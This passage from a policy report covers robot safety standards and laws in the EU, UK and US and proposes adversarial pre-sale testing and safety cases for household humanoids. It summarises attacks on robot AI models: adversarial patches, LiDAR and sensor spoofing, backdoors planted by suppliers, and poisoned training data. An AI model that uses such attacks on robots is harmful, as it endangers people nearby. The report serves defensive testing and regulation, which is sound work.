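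The European Union ties standards to law more formally. A law sets a general requirement, such as protecting software against corruption, and European standards bodies work out the technical details. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products built to the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may comply in another way but must then show that its solution is sufficient. If the standard includes no test with an adversarial patch, a manufacturer may gain the presumption of compliance without testing its product against one.

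### Safety standards and failure rates

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only for threats that could affect safety, such as a stranger moving an arm through an open network port. The standard does not prescribe a test in which someone tries to deceive the robot's vision model.

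Robot safety standards often rely on failure rates. Under ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, a common target called performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If *N* robots each run for *T* hours a year, and *q* is the rate of dangerous failures per hour, the expected number of dangerous failures a year is

*N · T · q*

For 10,000 robots that each run 1,000 hours a year, the target allows fewer than 10 failures a year. This figure is an average, not a worst case, because it describes faults that arise by chance. In road tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, laser pulses hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR sensor without damaging it. A stop function that relied on such a sensor could meet the hourly target and still fail almost every time someone attacked it. Safety-rated scanners must also withstand interference from certain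 lamps and other scanners, but an attacker can choose pulses that the interference test doesn't include.

### Service robots and humanoids

Household robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. Its planned replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in June 2026. The draft covers robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions under which they may touch people. ISO's summary mentions functional safety (the reliability of the parts that perform safety functions) but not deliberate interference.

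ISO is developing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, on legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) was still a committee draft in June 2026. It addresses the problem that a humanoid has no simple safe state, because it falls over without power.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A humanoid in a kitchen, shop or theme park is outside its scope, and ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for those settings. The draft also excludes robots that rely entirely on an operator to control their speed and direction, which could leave out some teleoperated humanoids.

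ISO 25785-1 covers intended use and specified kinds of misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. In machine safety, foreseeable misuse usually means predictable behaviour, such as reaching past a guard to free a jammed part. Playing a tone to disturb a humanoid's gyroscope is neither intended use nor foreseeable misuse in that sense. A manufacturer could probably meet the standard without testing for that attack, unless the final text explicitly includes sabotage.

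ISO 26264-1 covers data sets for humanoids, not finished robots. A data standard could make provenance records easier to compare, but following one would not prove that a model has no backdoor.

Two other documents on humanoids are plans for future standards, so no robot can pass or fail them. A study group of the engineering association IEEE published a report in 2025 on the standards humanoids need, focusing on classification, stability and interaction with people. China's standards committee for humanoids published a framework in 2026 with a branch for safety and ethics, but any tests would have to come from the individual standards written under it.

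### Penetration tests under IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems, and it considers attackers from the start. It defines four security levels by the attacker a system must withstand:

- level 1: someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident,
- level 2: a deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills,
- level 3: an attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specialised skills,
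- level 4: an attacker with sophisticated means and extensive resources.

These levels resemble a threat model, but they don't include the attacker's goal or which parts of the robot the attacker can reach. Exploiting the same flaw can also require less skill over time, because copying a published attack takes much less expertise than discovering it.

Part 4-1 of the series requires developers to test for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. A competent test of the Unitree G1 that included the cloud service would have had a good chance of finding the missing ownership check behind UniBLEed.

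However, the series was written for controllers and networks, and has no specific test for vision models or spoofed sensors. A robot could comply with it and still drop a cup whenever a patterned ball is on the table. Compliance is also voluntary, and factory operators are more likely to demand it than people buying a robot vacuum.

### European law on attacks that cause physical danger

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Under its section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record evidence of interference with that software.

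Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to danger, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. This goes further than the usual idea of foreseeable misuse. A humanoid that any stranger nearby could take over by Bluetooth would probably not comply. Aiming a laser at a LiDAR could count as a malicious attempt to influence the control system, even though it leaves the software untouched.

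How far a manufacturer must go depends on what counts as "foreseeable". Researchers have published LiDAR attacks since at least 2015, so a manufacturer can hardly call them unknown, but it could still argue that nobody is likely to carry one out in a living room. The regulation doesn't resolve this, because it prescribes no test, attacker's budget or maximum acceptable success rate for attacks.

An outside body must assess some machines, including those in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. This requirement may therefore not apply to a VLA if the manufacturer leaves safety to a conventional filter and stop circuit. That design could be sensible, but the filter still needs accurate distance measurements.

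The Machinery Regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Robot vacuums probably belong to this group. It is less clear whether a humanoid that does chores is a household appliance.

### European law on connected products

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection, including robot vacuums and humanoids. It also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs that service for one of its functions, as many robot vacuums do.

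Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, including those in products already on the market. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This should reveal more software attacks. It will do less to reveal attacks that use adversarial patches or lasers, because a manufacturer can't report an attack that it mistook for an ordinary robot error.

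The main duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale and must be protected against unauthorised access. Manufacturers must test their products' security regularly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A robot vacuum that any other customer can control would break these rules. Most manufacturers, however, may assess their own products.

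It is less clear whether the Act covers adversarial patches. It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". A manufacturer could therefore argue that a patch tested only in simulation does not qualify, but this would be harder to argue about a printed patch that had stopped the same model on a real robot arm.

Until the main duties apply, rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive provide some protection. Since 1 August 2025, they have required many internet-connected products to protect networks and personal data. They cover a robot vacuum that leaks video, for example, but not a robot that misreads a sign.

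### Manipulated inputs in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing attacks on robot models. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. These include the backdoors and adversarial patches that researchers have tested on vision-language-action models (VLAs).

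The article applies only to high-risk systems, though. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if EU product law also requires an outside body to assess the product. A model that only decides how to grasp a cup may not be high-risk if a separate system keeps the robot's arm away from people.

The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also changed the rules for machinery, so requirements for AI in robots may come through the Machinery Regulation rather than directly through Article 15 of the AI Act.

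Article 15 sets no pass mark, even when it applies. A developer could train a model against one patch, test it against the same patch and claim to have taken measures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that such training could leave a model with almost no protection against a different attack. The standards that support the article will therefore need to require tests with adaptive attacks if it is to do much to protect robots.

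### The United Kingdom's rules for connected products

Since 29 April 2024, the United Kingdom has required manufacturers of connected consumer products to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. The password rule targets weaknesses like the one in the Unitree Go1's remote-access service, but it would not have prevented DJI's server from giving one customer access to other people's vacuums. None of these rules requires a manufacturer to test its robot against attacks before selling it.

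### The American listing of foreign-produced robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. New models on that list cannot receive the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC acted on a determination by a group of government security bodies that the White House had convened (FCC, 2026). The law requires the agency to implement such determinations.

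Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the definition. The listing covers a mobile machine that

- moves on the ground,
- operates at a distance from a person, using commands or sensor data,
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station,
- has a sensor for its surroundings and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second,
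- runs software, on board or remotely, that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

The software can include the weights of an AI model. The definition is broad enough to include household machines, and the FCC has confirmed that it covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers (National Law Review, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*). On 20 August, the agency added that the definition may also cover automated guided vehicles, which carry goods along set paths (Crowell & Moring, *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, 2026).

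The exclusions are connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones (which have their own entry on the list), underwater vehicles, regulated medical and mobility devices, and fixed robots for industrial or medical use. The last exclusion exempts an industrial arm bolted to a table, although researchers have carried out most of their physical patch attacks on arms of that general kind.

The listing is also limited to new models. A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) says that shops may continue to sell previously authorised models, that owners may keep using their robots, and that the listing does not affect purchases or use by the federal government. A humanoid model with a known flaw can therefore stay on the market if the FCC authorised it before the listing.

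### What counts as foreign-produced

The listing does not cover a robot that qualifies as a "domestic end product" under the government's Buy American rules. To qualify, the manufacturer must build the robot in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

Lawyers disagree about one possible exception. Morgan Lewis points out that the Buy American rules generally waive the component test for goods sold off the shelf, but still require them to be manufactured in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* argues that the waiver applies only to government purchases, so it can't help a company selling robots to the public.

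The notice describes the equipment as "identified by place of production, not by entity", so the company's nationality does not matter. An American firm that builds its robots in Taiwan falls under the listing, while a foreign-owned firm can avoid it by building in Ohio with enough American parts.

### Security reasons and a test of origin

According to the determination, attackers could manipulate a networked robot's data and movements, use it to spy on Americans or take control of it. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the determination cites three sets of published flaws, including UniPwn. The government also had an economic reason. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* reports that the determination calls for a secure domestic supply chain and industrial base.

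The flaws are real, but the listing does not depend on whether a robot has them. Suppose a company builds the same robot in Ohio, with 70% American components, and in South Korea. Both versions have a login check that anyone can bypass. The company can seek authorisation for the Ohio version as usual, but the Korean version needs an exemption. If the company repaired the login check only in the Korean version, that version would be safer but would still need the exemption.

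The component test is an especially poor guide to the safety of an AI model, because a free base model adds nothing to the cost of components, even if it was trained abroad. An American-made humanoid could therefore contain a backdoored foreign model and still count as domestic.

A better argument for considering origin is that a manufacturer can change a robot's software after a laboratory has tested it. A government that can compel a manufacturer to misuse its update service could affect a whole fleet, and no test on the delivered robot would rule that out. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that importing highly autonomous robots under foreign control could become similar to importing foreign soldiers. This argument supports examining who controls a robot's software and cloud service. Where the robot is assembled and the price of its motors are rather indirect evidence of that.

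The listing sets no security standard for robots to meet, though one supporter quoted by the FCC, the America First Policy Institute, says that no foreign-produced robot should enter the market "without meeting the highest security standards".

### Exemptions by conditional approval

A foreign producer can apply for a conditional approval, which exempts a model or a whole class of robots. Only the Department of War may grant one for robots, and the deadline for applications is 1 January 2028. Morgan Lewis lists the information an applicant must supply:

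- owners, directors and any foreign government influence,
- all components with their countries of origin, the source of the software, and who provides updates,
- a dated plan for moving production to the United States, with investment, hiring and quarterly reports.

The details about software and updates could help officials judge who controls a robot. But the list includes no penetration test, no attack on the sensors and no measure of how the robot behaves when someone feeds its model deceptive inputs. National Law Review describes the process as closer to a commitment to manufacture in the United States than to a purely technical security audit.

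The FCC granted its first conditional approvals for robots on 9 September, covering four Husqvarna lawn mowers, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports that by late October ANSCER Robotics, Matic Robots, Volley Automation, Vulcan Robotics, Haystack Robotics and the South Korean company T-Robotics had also received approvals. T-Robotics' approval covers its entire class of automated guided vehicles.

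ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* (2026) says that Matic must keep to its production plan and meet "updated product-vetting requirements." The vetting might include security tests, but the article does not describe any.

In November, the FCC reported that approvals took an average of 24 days, down from 40, and that it had approved 71 companies across all the product categories on the Covered List, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). The agency said those companies had promised $4.4 billion in investment and 4,700 American jobs. It measured the programme's success partly by investment, which is not evidence of how well the approved robots withstand attack.

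### Updates to robots already on sale

The FCC normally prohibits changes to authorised equipment once it is on the list, which could have blocked security patches. On the day of the listing, the agency therefore issued a waiver that allows certain software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029. Unless the waiver is extended, a household that buys an older model in 2028 could lose these updates within a year or so.

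The waiver does not cover hardware. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC granted the first hardware waiver for robots on 22 October, allowing Intel to modify automated guided vehicles in its own factories for one year. A manufacturer would presumably need a similar waiver to replace an older LiDAR with one that resists spoofing, or to shield a touch sensor against radio interference. It also couldn't sell the improved robot as a new foreign-produced model without an exemption. The listing may therefore keep older, weaker hardware on sale for longer.

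### Objections on cost and supply

Many American robot makers depend on foreign parts. Digital Trends reports that founders say the 65% threshold is almost impossible to meet now, because some motors, sensors and actuators are too expensive, too slow to obtain or unavailable from American suppliers. Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics still welcomed the rule as protection against cheaper Chinese competitors.

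A survey by the industry group MassRobotics found the same split. Of 14 companies, six called the ruling beneficial, six called it detrimental and two expected no effect, according to *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions* (Demaitre, 2026). The sample is too small to show much about the industry as a whole. Opinions largely depended on where a company already produced its robots.

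Critics quoted in IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* call the measure "market protectionism". Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components company Novanta, told Manufacturing Dive that the measure's "ultimate purpose" was to encourage domestic production, though he thought it could be effective. Drones provide some evidence that such a listing can reduce imports. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70% year on year after the FCC listed the manufacturer DJI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*.

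Research could suffer as well. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that American researchers rely overwhelmingly on Unitree's robots because no other humanoid on the market offers an open development platform. An analyst quoted by The Robot Report warned that the measure could cut researchers off from future low-cost models before comparable Western ones exist. The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign-produced robots a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. This limit could also affect security researchers, who need robots to examine.

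### Later changes and pending bills

Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has also refused authorisation to devices with certain chips and other logic components from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei, wherever the devices are made. The agency has proposed that manufacturers disclose lists of the hardware and software components in their products. These lists would help a manufacturer or regulator find every robot that contains a flawed program, but they would not show how a robot responds to an attack.

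Congress is considering narrower limits on government purchases, based on who produces the robots. The GUARD Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2026 as part of its annual defence bill, would stop the Department of Defense from buying humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, including China. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the act would not affect private buyers and still awaited final passage in August. The Robot Report describes another bill, introduced in November 2025, that would bar the federal government from buying AI-equipped humanoids from companies that supply the armed forces of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

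### Adversarial testing in each instrument

Adversarial testing means trying to make a robot fail by breaking into its software or feeding misleading inputs to its sensors or model.

| Instrument | Robots covered | Status or date | Adversarial testing demanded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Published 2025 | No test of deceived vision models; cybersecurity only where it affects safety |
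| ISO 13482 revision | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft in June 2026 | ISO's summary mentions none |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces with restricted public access | Committee draft in June 2026 | ISO's summary mentions none |
| IEEE report; Chinese framework | Humanoids | 2025; 2026 | No; both plan future standards |
| IEC 62443 | Robots in industrial control systems | Available now; voluntary | Yes, for software and networks |
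| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machinery, but not many household appliances | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No set test, but controls must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected robots | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Regular security tests, with no specific test of patches or false sensor signals |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Robots with high-risk AI, possibly through machinery rules | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No set test, but developers must address manipulated inputs and poisoned data where appropriate |
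| UK connected-product rules | Connected consumer robots | Since 29 April 2024 | No |
| FCC listing | New foreign-produced mobile robots over 4.4 pounds | Since 28 July 2026 | No |

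## What should a robot have to prove before it is sold?

Current standards and laws rarely require anyone to test a robot by attacking it before it goes on sale. Such a test would have to specify where people will use the robot, who might attack it, which harms count, and how hard the testers must look for a weakness.

### The use and the people nearby

A robot that carries dishes in a home with children needs different tests from one that moves boxes in a locked warehouse. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of the IEEE study group, puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and warns that one of that weight could fall on a pet, a toddler or an elderly person and trap them. Members of the public interviewed for *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) wanted robots meant to support wellbeing to be tested extensively on a diverse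 range of people, and worried about children in particular.

A manufacturer could make the test easier by excluding difficult conditions, such as by saying the robot isn't meant for homes with toddlers. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, sensibly requires manufacturers to consider excluded conditions too. For example, a manufacturer that excludes snow from a vehicle's stated use must still argue that the vehicle can stop safely if snow falls without warning (UL, 2023). By the same reasoning, a robot maker would have to show what happens when a neighbour visits with a toddler.

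### Four kinds of attacker

The IEC 62443 security levels describe an attacker's skill and resources but not what the attacker can reach. A robot test needs to specify all three. The table gives one possible set of attackers.

| Attacker | Knowledge and access | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Can see and speak to the robot; has a printer and a few minutes | Put signs and published patterns in view; make misleading requests |
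| Skilled person nearby | Owns an identical robot; brings lasers, loudspeakers or radio equipment | Spoof each sensor; design new patches; attack Bluetooth and Wi-Fi |
| Remote attacker | Owns an identical robot and has a customer account | Try to reach other customers' cameras, data and motors |
| Supplier | Can alter training data, model weights or updates | Plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy and see whether the manufacturer's checks find it |

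Tests for attacks by a passer-by should include every published pattern and sign, because printing a pattern takes far less skill than designing one. The test for a backdoor planted by a supplier should cover the manufacturer's checks rather than the robot itself, since ordinary trials would probably never include the backdoor's trigger.

A test also needs to specify how much time and equipment each attacker has. Laflamme spent about three months on the Unitree G1 before he published the UniBLEed flaws, so a one-week penetration test might well have missed them.

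Searching for attacks in simulation can be cheaper than testing physical robots. The security company VicOne sells a tool for this. In a sponsored article in The Robot Report, *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), it argues that manufacturers should test realistic attacks before deployment. But passing only in simulation is weak evidence that a robot can withstand attacks. In the *Phantom Menace* experiments, π0-fast coped fairly well with simulated camera attacks but failed every physical trial.

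### Measuring injury and privacy loss

Since the task success rate does not record injuries or leaked data, a test before sale needs four other measurements:

- the force and pressure of each contact with a dummy fitted with sensors,
- the robot's highest speed within a set distance of a person, tracked by separate equipment,
- the number of falls, and how many of them hit the dummy,
- the private data that leaves the robot, and the number of households exposed.

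ISO/TS 15066 already sets limits on contact force. According to *Test Benches*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, collision loads must stay below these limits wherever contact with people is possible. ISO/TS 15066 covers industrial workplaces and therefore adult workers, so a test for home robots would need separate limits for children.

A robot that hardly moves would do well on the first three measurements, so testers should also check that a robot can do its ordinary work with the same settings. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring how often a defence blocks a safe action and how much delay and computation it adds.

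Liu and colleagues also recommend recording, in every attacked trial, what the robot's world model predicted, what its safety check decided, and what the robot did. These records would show how often the check approves a movement that turns out to be dangerous. They found no public benchmark that measures this. Trials should also continue after the attack stops, because false information may remain in the robot's memory and affect what it does later.

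### What a run of clean trials proves

Let *p* be the true share of trials in which the robot causes harm. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*, which is about *3/n* when *n* is large.

The bound is just under 1% after 300 clean trials but 26% after ten, so a robot that passes all ten may still cause harm in a quarter of such trials. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to support a claim of under 1%.

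Even a 1% rate of harm may be far too high. At that rate, a robot that performs 20 tasks a day under the tested conditions would cause harm every five days on average. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without harm.

The formula also fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose the testers run 30 trials in each of ten kitchens, and the outcome depends entirely on the kitchen's layout and lighting. They then have only ten independent results, so the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

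A manufacturer could pass the test by luck if it repeats it enough times. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the manufacturer can try 20 times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one such run rises to 63%. Testers should therefore register each attempt in advance and publish all the results.

According to the policy paper *Embodied AI* (2025), developers increasingly rely on statistical evidence because nobody can test every situation a robot might meet. Such evidence is useful for judging ordinary reliability, but less so for judging security, because an attacker can deliberately look for the situations in which the robot fails.

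### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

Suppose a printed sign makes a robot hit someone in only one of 10,000 combinations of wording, position and lighting. If testers pick 300 combinations at random, they have a 97% chance of seeing no failure. They would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is under 1%. But an attacker with an identical robot can work through the combinations in private, find the harmful one and use it every time.

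Running more random trials helps only slowly, so Liu and colleagues recommend that testers search across robot poses, room layouts and lighting for the most harmful case instead of averaging over them.

A better test has two stages. The testers first spend a fixed budget looking for the most harmful attack, with full knowledge of the robot's defences. They then measure how often that attack works in new trials, because an attack that looked best among hundreds of candidates may have done so partly by luck. The formula applies here, but the bound holds only for that one attack.

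A search that finds nothing proves little. Let *p* now be the chance that a competent team finds a serious attack within the budget. If three independent teams all fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of 63% for *p*. Ten failed teams would lower the bound to 26%, but few manufacturers could pay for ten. A certificate should therefore state who attacked the robot, for how long and with what access, instead of calling the robot "secure".

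### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to one version of a robot. New model weights can change how it reacts to every adversarial patch, and a software update can raise its maximum speed. A manufacturer should repeat the test after any update that changes the model, a sensor or a safety limit.

Rerunning the old attacks takes little work, but a major update also needs a new search for attacks, because an attacker can design new adversarial patches for the new weights.

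If a manufacturer makes an urgent repair that doesn't change the model, such as adding a missing password check, delaying it for several weeks could do more harm than shortening the test.

### Benchmarks and certificates of 2025 and 2026

Robot makers still have no common test even for ordinary performance. In *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots*, Hernández Dalas (2026) quotes a representative of the standards body ASTM International as saying that marketing videos have taken the place of such a test. NIST, the US measurement agency, has proposed a benchmark that includes tests of how humanoids move. The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, 2026) lists certification of quality and performance as one of five gaps. It draws on a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives.

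Academic benchmarks examine in more detail how models fail. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs against 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, in 93,800 simulated trials. The disturbances included blurred images, delayed commands and competing text in the instruction. The models completed 79 to 97% of tasks under normal conditions but only 40 to 63% when disturbed.

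The results also show that an average can hide a serious weakness. OpenVLA-OFT kept 53% of its normal success rate across all disturbances, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained competing text. It would have passed a test that required an average of 50%. Chen and colleagues measured only task success, and they chose the disturbances in advance, so no attacker looked for worse ones.

*AttackVLA* tests patches, altered instructions and backdoors on three models, and repeats a few of the attacks on a real arm. One type of patch made OpenVLA fail 100% of simulated trials, SpatialVLA 55% and π0-fast 25%. Two other patch attacks could not run on π0-fast because they require a way of encoding movements that it doesn't use. A robot may therefore look robust against a fixed list of attacks only because they don't suit its design. When an attack is meant to ruin a task, the benchmark counts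 every failed task as a success for the attacker, whether or not the robot would have hurt anyone.

Fraunhofer IPA (2026) offers a benchmark for whole robots as an independent assessment for manufacturers and buyers. The science news service idw reports that it measures collision forces, stability and behaviour during failures. Four further modules cover handling of vulnerabilities, secure development, network security and resistance to penetration. The institute first applied the full benchmark to a Unitree G1. Customers can also order single modules, according to Valve World Expo's *Humanoid robots A benchmark for industrial applications*, so a manufacturer could choose only the ones it expects to do well on.

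Some robots already have security certificates. The testing company TÜV Rheinland certified the humanoid Mornine under EU rules for machinery, radio equipment, and cybersecurity and data protection, according to the robot's manufacturer, AiMOGA (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). In February 2026, another testing company, SGS, verified a Dobot industrial arm against the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218. SGS lists access control, secure communication and software updates among the subjects it assessed, but not sensor spoofing or adversarial patches.

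None of these schemes appears to measure how hard a robot hits someone while it is under attack. Fraunhofer IPA already has the force sensors and the penetration test, so combining the two would be a fairly small step. Failure First plans to certify humanoids and VLAs against patches and other attacks, with thresholds that depend on the severity of harm. It does not expect to offer certificates before the second quarter of 2027, and so far the only description of these plans is its own.

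### How a safety case works

A manufacturer can use test results as part of a safety case. UL 4600 sets out what such a case should contain for an autonomous vehicle. UL published it in 2020, and the third edition added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A safety case has three parts:

- a claim, which is a statement about safety that could turn out to be false,
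- an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim,
- evidence, such as test results, design analysis and data from vehicles in use.

Under UL's safety standard for autonomous vehicles, assessors check whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. The standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. Philip Koopman, the engineer who contributed most to the standard's technical content, told Mobility Engineering Technology, "We're not standardizing the product" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*).

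Much of UL 4600 would suit robots. It covers misleading sensor data, malicious physical acts, software updates and cloud services that help control the vehicle. It requires a security plan but specifies little of what the plan must contain. It also doesn't cover whether a remote operator can control the vehicle safely, which matters for humanoids because people often control them remotely.

How much a safety case can be trusted depends on how hard people have tried to disprove it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) warns that people who check an argument tend to look for confirmation. It recommends recording specific doubts, called defeaters. The manufacturer must then show that each doubt is unfounded, or change the robot or the argument. An assessor can also write a case that the robot is unsafe and see whether the manufacturer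 can refute it.

### One claim for a household humanoid

Consider a humanoid that carries crockery in homes. Part of its safety case might read as follows.

- **Claim:** The robot's arm never presses on a person harder than the limit for that part of the body, even if a visitor puts printed patterns in view.
- **Argument:** Mechanical clutches in the joints slip before the arm can exceed the limit, whatever movement the model chooses.
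- **Evidence:** Force measurements on a dummy in many arm positions, an inspection of the clutches, and trials with the most harmful patterns the testers could find.

This argument is fairly strong because the clutches don't depend on the camera or the software. An assessor could still object that a clutch limits steady pressure but not the brief impact of a fast-moving arm. The manufacturer would have to measure impacts too, and perhaps lower the arm's maximum speed.

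A second objection is that a broken plate can cut someone with very little force. More force measurements would not answer this objection. The manufacturer could limit the robot to unbreakable crockery, or add a separate claim about sharp objects and support it with evidence.

The assessor might also point out that the clutches do nothing if the whole robot falls over. A 66-kilogram humanoid releases about 390 joules when its centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, and it has no simple safe state that would prevent the fall. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate claim about falls, including those caused by false balance readings.

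Once the robot is on sale, its manufacturer can check these claims against what happens in homes. If the safety case includes a claim of at most one fall per 10,000 hours and the robots fall ten times as often, the claim is false, and the manufacturer has to revise the robot or the safety case.

### Pass marks, scaled thresholds and safety cases

One approach is to set the same pass mark for every robot. Fraunhofer IPA does this for contact force, with limits that apply wherever a robot may touch someone. Nobody appears to have proposed a single pass mark for resistance to attack.

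Other organisations prefer thresholds that depend on the robot and its setting. Prather and Keller's study group argues that uses of humanoids differ in risk and need a shared classification. Fraunhofer's *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* requires a higher level of safety for loading trucks than for operating a machine. Thresholds for resisting attacks could depend on a robot's mass, its strength and whether children are present.

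Koopman favours using a safety case to show that a system is "acceptable", which he defines as meeting all safety constraints rather than a universal number (Koopman, 2024). In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025), he also asks who would ensure that nobody deliberately abuses an autonomous system, which any safety case for a robot would have to answer.

Manufacturers could game all three approaches. With a fixed test, they can train the model against the known attacks, which may leave it almost unprotected against others. Keeping the attacks secret and changing them every year would make this harder. Scaled thresholds give manufacturers a reason to describe a household robot as workshop equipment. With a safety case, they can choose easy claims or write the argument after finishing the design. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) identifies such after-the-fact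 arguments and empty paperwork as weaknesses of current practice. UL 4600 relies on both self-assessment and independent assessment, and a scheme for robots should keep the independent assessment.

Searching for attacks costs small firms more than running the trials. Running 300 trials at two minutes each takes ten hours. A $100,000 search would add $2 to the price of each robot for a company that sells 50,000, but $2,000 for one that sells 50. Scaled thresholds would let makers of light, slow robots skip some physical tests, though a robot vacuum with a camera would still need a thorough test of its cloud service. A safety case requires specialist staff, and UL 4600 alone is 291 pages long. But a safety case can reuse evidence from other standards, so a small firm could buy a stop circuit that someone else has already tested.

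Buyers can compare robots most easily when all of them were given the same test. Scaled thresholds allow comparison within a class. Safety cases are harder to compare because two of them may contain entirely different claims. Scores for resistance to attack are comparable only if the testers had the same budget and access for each robot.

Combining numerical limits with a safety case therefore seems best. Regulators could set limits, scaled to the setting, on measurable quantities such as force, speed and falls. The safety case would contain an argument for why the robot stays within those limits under attack and a record of how thoroughly the testers searched for violations.

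Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. UL 4600 leaves that decision to policymakers, and Li and colleagues find little consensus on what is acceptable in homes and public places. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a bill before the US Congress would require a safety case showing that driverless trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automated driving. A household humanoid is harder to judge by comparison, because the alternative might be a paid carer, a simpler machine or no help at all.

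## How should the risk of attack be weighed against the benefits of robots?

Testing before sale can estimate how a robot behaves under attack, but it can't determine whether the remaining risk is worth taking. That depends on how much good the robot does, who benefits, and what would happen without it. Robotaxis have a long record from which to judge these things, but household humanoids have almost none.

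### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it estimates a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes.

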